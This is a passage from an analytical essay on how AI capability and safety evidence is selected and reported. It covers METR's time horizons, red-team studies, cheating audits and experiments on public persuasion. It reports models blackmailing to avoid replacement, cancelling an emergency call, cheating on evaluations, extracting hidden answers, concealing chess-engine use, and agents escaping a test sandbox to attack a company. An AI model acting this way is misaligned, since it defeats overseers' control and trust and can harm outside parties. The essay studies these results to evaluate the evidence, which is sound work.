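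The number of attempts matters most when a model is inconsistent. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Its success rate could therefore be about 67% if one success in six attempts is enough, or 33% if all six must succeed. A scientist who can easily check the answers may care about the first figure, while someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised should care about the second.

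### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart of time horizons invites nearly all of these choices, and people who want to show that AI is advancing quickly often cite it. METR pays experts to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes an expert. The curve is equivalent to:

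p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The chart plots h against each model's release date.

The 50% threshold has a large effect on the headline. Suppose b is 1 and h is four hours. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks, and a 98% chance only on tasks of about five minutes. You could describe this model as able to do four-hour tasks or as able to reliably do five-minute tasks. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but doesn't attempt 99% because that would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

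In a list of common misreadings published by METR, one of the chart's main creators stresses that the horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone, because AI models are usually much faster than people. People also can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more and failures take time to find and fix.

The same author warns against treating the numbers as precise. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Quoting only the central estimate makes the measurement look much more precise than METR considers it.

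The choice of tasks matters even more. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but METR found that horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. A speaker who generalises from the main chart to office work is therefore making a very large assumption.

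A model's reported time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve chosen to fit the data. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. An outside critique, *How to game the METR plot*, gives an example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but its official horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The critique also objects to people drawing sweeping conclusions about AI timelines and competition between countries from just 14 tasks.

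Newer models have also been difficult to measure. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the runs in which it cheated. By May 2026, METR had also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

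METR released an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

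Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To see how progress differs between tasks, readers need both these results and the chart, which shows how quickly models are improving on the other tasks.

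How fast progress appears also depends on the period someone chooses. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days with its revised tasks, close to its earlier estimate of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay about that revision, instead emphasises the recent tenfold increase per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. If the horizon is now 40 working hours, the long-run trend would take it to about 13 working weeks in two years, and the recent trend to about two working years. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which makes the trend look steadier than it has been.

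METR's publishing rule is fairly reassuring because it reports a time horizon for any public model, whatever the result, once it has an estimate it considers reliable. But METR doesn't have time to test every model, and it says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable ones.

### What a denominator adds

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Without the number of problems attempted, readers could not tell whether the model had solved nearly all of them or a tiny share. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

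The 9% rate shows that the model usually failed, even though it produced hundreds of results. It also gives a mathematician with a similar problem some idea of what to expect from one try, and allows a fair comparison if a later model attempts the same list. However, "solutions or progress" combines complete answers with partial ones, and the rate depends on which problems OpenAI included. The same model would have had a higher rate on a list of easier problems.

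Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates a model's ability, but a correct proof is no less correct or impressive if the model failed on ten other problems. The number of failures matters for claims about reliability and cost, but much less for the claim that AI can now do original mathematics.

### Can selection explain the progress?

Companies that show their best benchmarks, setups and attempts could make AI progress look much faster than it is, but only if their selection gets stronger with every new model. A company that always exaggerates by the same amount makes all its models look better without changing its apparent rate of improvement. Testing many more variants adds little to the exaggeration, since going from the best of 27 to the best of 10,000 adds less than two standard errors, or about 20 points in the Arena example.

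Results on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup are a stronger check, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and OpenAI could not choose the harness. OpenAI's models rose from 0.43% to 70.3% on the standard setup during 2026. Switching to the adapted setup adds another 30 points to the newest model's score, which is a large distortion but much smaller than the roughly 70-point gain on the standard setup.

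The time-horizon trend also holds under harsh assumptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours in the autumn of 2026, about 40 times as long. Even if METR's estimate for Astra were four times too high and its estimate for Claude were only half the true value, the horizon would still have grown fivefold in about a year and a half, doubling roughly every eight months. METR changed its tasks in between, so this comparison is approximate, but the January revision barely changed the long-run trend.

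These checks can't show that AI is improving equally fast at everything. Companies train their models on tasks that a computer can score, and the METR author says test-builders mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Progress on such tasks may be faster than on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

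However, selection can easily decide a close ranking. Four other models ranked within the 17-point gap between identical copies on Chatbot Arena, and the two-point lead in Epoch's index reverses when the subject is software. In November, Mowshowitz noted that Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting led an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but tied with its rivals one setting lower. An advertiser can probably find a genuine chart to support calling any of these models the best.

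## Choosing which red-team examples and incidents to show

Whoever publishes a red-team example has usually chosen both where to look for bad behaviour and which finding to show. People then use the transcript to support very different claims.

The most modest claim is that the behaviour is possible. One transcript can establish this, as an existence proof, provided that the model really produced it and nobody simply told it to. To claim that the behaviour is common in the test, a speaker also needs the number of runs, the number that went wrong, and a comparison in which the tester removed the supposed cause. To claim that it is likely in ordinary use, the speaker must know how often users put the model in a similar situation:

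rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

To fully estimate how often a model will misbehave, we would multiply its rate of misbehavior in each kind of situation by how often that situation occurs, then add up the results. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 90% of the runs of a test. With that same test result, it will blackmail someone in nearly 1% of sessions if one session in a hundred resembles the test, but only about once in 11 million sessions if one in ten million does.

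### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test set at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the card's finding that the model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement didn't share its values.

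News reports varied in how much of this they kept. Fortune (2025) said the blackmail happened "in a fictional test" and that testers had prompted the model to think about the long term. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline without the conditions, which makes the figure look like a fact about the model in general. The headline of Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* doesn't mention a test, and it replaces the fictional engineer with the model's real creators. The article does describe the scenario, but it says the testers prompted the model to consider its available courses of action, which is a milder instruction than asking it to think about its own goals.

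The headlines also left out that 84% was the rate in the gentler version of the scenario, a detail that would have made the story more frightening.

Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers in June. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces its first chart, which gives blackmail rates out of 100 runs for five of them: 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The caption refers readers to a later chart for the other 11, so anyone who stopped at the first chart wouldn't see their results.

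The study also included a scenario in which an executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model could cancel the emergency call. Seven of the ten models charted cancelled it in more than half of their runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic labelled this scenario "highly unrealistic" and excluded from the chart any model that cancelled the call more than 1% of the time when the scenario gave it no reason to let the executive die.

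Anthropic stated plainly that it had designed the scenarios so that the models had no ethical way to achieve their goals, and that the models preferred ethical means when they had any. It knew of no similar harmful behavior in real use. It also suspected that putting so many important facts side by side had encouraged the models to use them all. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

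Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, which makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as role-play. But the researchers didn't assign that belief at random, so something else about those runs may explain the difference.

VentureBeat led with the highest figure, "up to 96%", and reported that models from every major provider had shown a willingness to sabotage their employers when their goals or existence were under threat. Anthropic had written that the models did so "in at least some cases", and when it was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. VentureBeat's sentence lacks both qualifications, though VentureBeat did say that the environments were simulated. An article has more room than a headline for such details. Fortune (2025) fitted more of them into a single sentence about the server room, writing that most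 models were willing to let the executive die "in the constructed scenario" when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals.

### Chimpanzees and anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticizes this kind of evidence in detail. It reviews research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers wrote down impressive feats like this without considering whether they might have occurred by chance. Collaborators accused Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko, of cherry-picking anecdotes for the media.

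The excitement about apes learning sign language ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace kept a complete record of the interactions between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was repeated begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. In one widely told story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies have no control condition and show only that a model sometimes falls short of perfect behaviour, which randomness alone could produce. They think the blackmail scenario reveals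 relatively little about how prone models are to such behaviour, because the researchers had closed off the alternatives and put strong pressure on the model. They ask for better methods because they take the risk seriously.

A researcher who had worked on the blackmail study accepted much of this in a public reply, but argued that the evidence required depends on the purpose. Measuring how prone a model is to misbehave requires controls, since anyone can make a model misbehave by instructing it to. One demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of a sophisticated plan, if the plan is too elaborate to be an accident. Red-teaming is an attempt to refute a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its specification, and one counterexample is enough. The blackmail study was red-teaming, and the researcher rejected the suggestion that Anthropic had merely "admitted"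 in the supplementary material how contrived it was.

The caveats Willison quotes are prominent and blunt, which supports the researcher's last point. The logic about counterexamples is also sound, but the public argument is seldom about whether models always behave, and the headlines had presented a counterexample as a tendency. The reply's further point, that researchers often can't predict how the public will react to a finding, is fair for the TaskRabbit story. It is less convincing for the June study, because the May headlines had already shown how the blackmail result would be reported.

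The two sides disagreed most about language. Summerfield and colleagues object to describing models as "willing" to do harm, and compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The reply uses the same comparison to argue that if a model plays characters, the one that matters is the helpful assistant, because users normally meet that one, and that it is reasonable to ask what that character wants. This doesn't settle whether a contrived scenario brings out the assistant's usual character or a different one.

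### Rare failures and clean tests

An example can deserve attention even if it isn't typical. If people use a model a billion times a day, a failure that happens once in a million uses will happen a thousand times a day. But counting failures this way can make almost any flaw sound alarming, so the count means little without some idea of how much harm each failure does.

Testing before release is poorly suited to finding failures this rare. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a test that found no failures. For small rates this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the true rate could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would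 complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still open | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use. Repeating one prompt three hundred times gives a limit on the failure rate for that prompt only.

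### Reassurance without an argument

The value of a clean result also depends on how hard the tester tried. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had argued that their models weren't dangerously capable. The companies had published results in which the models often performed well, but mostly hadn't explained why those results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI still placed it below the threshold for high risk and didn't explain what result would have changed its mind. A company that never specifies such a result can reach the same reassuring conclusion whatever the scores are.

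One of Stein-Perlman's examples is closer to plain omission. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said it no longer considered one of its biology tests a valid way to rule out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models had scored below the threshold on that test, without repeating the warning.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models' abilities by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt by the model. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, outside researchers redid Meta's test with better methods and raised the success rate from 5% to 100%.

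Stein-Perlman acknowledges that these examples are "cherry-picked", because the companies publish too little for a systematic check. The examples show that developers have sometimes badly underestimated their own models, but they are weaker support for the essay's broader claim that models' true capabilities are, overall, substantially greater than reported.

A reader of the essay defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a long memory or continuous learning, so a model could match experts on them and still be much less useful than they are in practice. That may well be right, but the companies could have made the argument in their reports.

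### "Every model cheated"

By 2026, testers were publishing rates of misbehaviour more often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often models broke the rules of cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut, and doesn't assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to detect attempts may have missed some.

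All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, as the headline of Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports. The article also gives the rates, each from 475 runs. The counts below are calculated from these rates, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* confirms the first count. The ranges are rough and assume the runs are independent.

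| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 475 | Rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5–10% |

GPT-5.4 cheated nearly twice as often as Mythos Preview. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, although it could easily explain the differences between neighbouring models in the table. A writer who wanted to reassure readers could report from the same data that the monitor found no cheating in 89% of runs. "All five cheated" is less informative than it sounds, because even if every model had cheated in only 1% of its runs, there would still have been a 96% chance of catching each of them at least once.

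Constantin's headline also leaves out that AISI reported attempts to cheat. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no model cheated undetected in the results it publishes. Constantin adds that most models wouldn't admit to doing anything wrong. AISI did find that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, but it allows that some may have misunderstood the rules.

In a case AISI calls particularly stark, a model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own testing systems that it set off a security alert. AISI discloses in the same paragraph that the task was misconfigured and impossible to solve. A journalist could make the incident sound much more dramatic by reporting only the alert.

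Rates need as much care as examples, because they can have different denominators. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs by 22 models. The 0.3% covers all logs, so it doesn't belong beside the other two. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in about 15% of all runs. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure, which means that the denominators explain only a small part of the gap. (Despite the title, one of the 22 models did not cheat under the basic instructions.)

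A small change in the instructions can also move a rate from one extreme to the other. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra used the program in none of five attempts, and lost. Five attempts is a small sample, and a model that used the program 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five about one time in 20, but chance can't plausibly explain the contrast with 20 out of 20. A writer could use the first result to call Astra a habitual cheat, or the second to suggest that it had misread an ambiguous rule, although the ambiguity is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the program.

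### Gray Swan's tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers many more models, and the company promises to publish every result. The cheating score is the average share of bad runs over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%.

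Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have had 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would be one bad run. Several other scores don't fit 125 equally weighted runs, so the real design must be more complicated, but the samples are evidently small. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. A rerun could therefore easily change the order of the models near the top, but it could not move Gemini 3.8 Flash into that group.

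The average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in each of the 25. The difference would matter to someone whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, so readers can check where the cheating occurs.

Supporters of OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite a genuine result. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's tests, while OpenAI's Astra cheated less than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests, which used newer models and different tasks. Google's newest models cheated more than both but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

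Even when a tracker records the denominator, readers may not see it reported correctly. Faisal writes that attacks on an Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which is impossible, since 14 successes out of 15 would be 93.3%. The figure is probably the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 17% chance of success. In a public contest to break models' safeguards, according to Gray Swan's figures, participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, and about three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never succeeded. The number of successes, 157,308, would sound much more alarming on its own.

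### Incidents without a denominator

Incidents from real use avoid the artificiality of a staged scenario, but they are seldom published with a count of uses. For example, the six misalignment reports that OpenAI released in September 2026 describe six incidents in half a year, which could have come from a thousand tasks or a billion. OpenAI is much better placed than its readers to know how many tasks its agents carried out in that time. If it published that number, readers could calculate a minimum rate, but not the true one, because OpenAI chose which incidents to report and can't have noticed every failure.

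AISI supplied more context when it described an incident during its own testing. It reported that the exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It also pointed out that the public doesn't get the models under these conditions, so readers know how far the exercise was from ordinary use.

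An incident during a test can still harm people outside it. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Because this happened in a test, it can't establish how often agents do such things for ordinary customers.

Outsiders have compiled much longer lists. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* displays 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, collected from public posts and sorted with a language model. It labels them as user reports, not verified events. The list can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought to look for, but without a count of total use it can't show how common they are. A rise in reports might only mean that more people were using agents.

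The site rates 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. A speaker who wants to alarm people can cite 121 cases of irreversible or critical harm, while one who wants to reassure them can say that four in five incidents did little damage. These shares probably don't hold for misbehaviour in general, because people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unwanted extra file, and they can't post about misbehaviour they never noticed.

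## How messages about AI change beliefs

Selective presentation misleads people only if it changes what they believe. Researchers have tested many messages about AI, and most found that a single message can raise people's estimates of the danger, at least for a few minutes. Messages change support for particular policies less reliably. The experiments rarely show how much of an effect comes from selection, because they compare people who saw one message with people who saw a different message or none, rather than with people who saw all the evidence.

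### Estimates of danger

The largest set of experiments tested whether stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people for three studies in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about existential risks. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

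The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines on people's ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
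| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines raised the existential rating by a modest amount, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only figure that supports the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A critic of existential-risk stories could still quote that genuine figure alone. Hoes and Gilardi's summary, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more careful than their title. A review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the result concerns individual readers. Existential-risk stories could still draw funding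 or regulators' attention away from present harms without changing what the average reader worries about.

Studies that ask people for a probability before and after a message have often found bigger changes. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven news articles and videos about AI risk to 50 Americans each. The mean estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points after each item. The largest rise followed Yudkowsky's essay in Time calling for AI development to be shut down. The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from people answering the same question twice with an obvious hint in between. For several items the median rose much less than the mean, which suggests that a few people raised their estimates by a very large amount.

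The survey at the Harvard book talk had the same weakness. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience before and after the talk, and 89 people answered both times. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. Because people chose from ranges, the median could move by 20 points if only a few of them switched to a different range.

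Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This self-selected audience may have been unusually open to the book's argument, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker, Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study.

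The event was at least partly two-sided, because Kestin spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares and raising counterarguments. Counterarguments seemed to have a much stronger effect in AI Impacts' informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The pollsters asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one argument, and asked again. In the first round, where each argument came with a list of counterarguments, seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 didn't change them. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

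If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 polls. But the pollsters didn't assign people to the two rounds at random, so the rounds could have differed in some other way. The evidence for a rise in the main round is weaker, because chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 20% and 15% about 7% of the time.

AI Impacts also found signs that many of the answers were close to noise. As a control, some participants read an "argument" for AI risk that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did little to raise estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, probably because hitting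 the same number twice is hard, and they gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1%".

The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the poll plausibly suggested that this figure may have pulled participants' estimates down, since they had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. A campaigner who quotes AI researchers' median forecast to alarm people could therefore reassure them instead.

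Longer readings can change broader opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are if opinions changed with how likely they are if opinions didn't, was about 147,000 to 1 for the first change and 37 to 1 for the second. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the changes. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI.

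The drop in confidence may also reflect how it was measured. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and every participant got them in the same order. If the later questions drew more doubtful answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

Another 718 participants in the same study read neutral explanations of AI that either described it in human terms or avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. This suggests that a speaker's choice of facts affects an audience more than the choice of words, though the study didn't compare the two directly.

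AI experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned them one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse of AI. The experts became slightly more concerned, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance and were similar for the warnings and the ordinary article.

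Field suggests that the experts held settled worldviews. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part, about 22 for each reading, so the study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Expected dates and support for policy

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date of an AI forecast affects people's concern about job loss and their policy preferences. They surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, reading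 a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment but still didn't change policy preferences.

The researchers also asked people when they expected AI to automate their own jobs and other people's. The forecasts made little difference to the answers, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a UC Merced news release. The release is less reliable on worry, because it states both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than an imminent date.

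That explanation assumes that the 2060 forecast worked better than the others. One forecast can pass the significance threshold and another miss it even when their effects are nearly equal, so comparing each forecast with the control group isn't enough to show that a later date causes more worry. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that a campaigner gains little by swapping a late forecast for an early one, at least when the subject is jobs. People may react differently to a forecast of extinction. They may also find early dates more credible now than in March 2024, because AI has advanced quickly.

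One-sided factual messages can affect policy views when the policy is closely related to the message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a text about how AI can help the environment, a text about its energy use and emissions, or no text. They then asked whether AI would affect the environment for better or worse, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart.

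The effects on support for policies were smaller. Measured on a similar scale, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069), although the abstract lists lower support for regulation among the findings. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because much of it was about saving energy in buildings. The negative text also increased pessimism about what AI would do to humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no clear effect.

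An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, also found that a short text can change support for AI. People who read that AI would bring social progress supported the technology more than those who read that it would open a Pandora's box. Pictures, even those of menacing robots from films, made no difference.

Campaigners have also tested which messages might get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk came fourth of six themes, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

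This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the top-ranked messages change anyone's beliefs or whether the low-ranked ones have no effect. Each theme had only three messages, and the mental-health theme did much worse because of a single unpopular one. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". Someone who followed this advice would choose true stories for their effect on the audience, without trying to show how often such harms happen.

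### Trust

A message can change how much people trust AI and its safeguards, as the fall in confidence in safety testing may show. Trust in the speaker can also change how well the message works. The Existential Risk Observatory found that items from outlets that more participants trusted, such as The Economist and CNN, generally raised awareness more than items from Fox News. But the outlets had published different stories, which may explain the difference. Brodeur and colleagues kept the message the same and attributed it to either a scientist or a journalist, which made almost no difference to the results.

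A speaker who selects evidence risks being found out. None of these experiments tested whether people who discover the missing results stop trusting that speaker, stop trusting everyone who talks about AI, or don't care. If they don't care, speakers have little reason to disclose how they chose their evidence.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these studies measured beliefs minutes after the message or, for the Harvard talk, about an hour after it began. The best recent evidence about what happens later comes from research on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that researchers contacted people again five to ten months after they had discussed an issue with an AI or a human persuader. In the paper's first two studies, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect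 had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

If the Harvard audience's average rise of about six points faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, it would have shrunk to roughly one point by the following winter. The comparison is loose because a conversation on a screen is different from a public lecture. People also rarely hear only one message about AI. Someone who follows a campaigner or a company online may see selected results every week, which could keep a belief in place even if the effect of each post fades quickly.

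### The missing experiment

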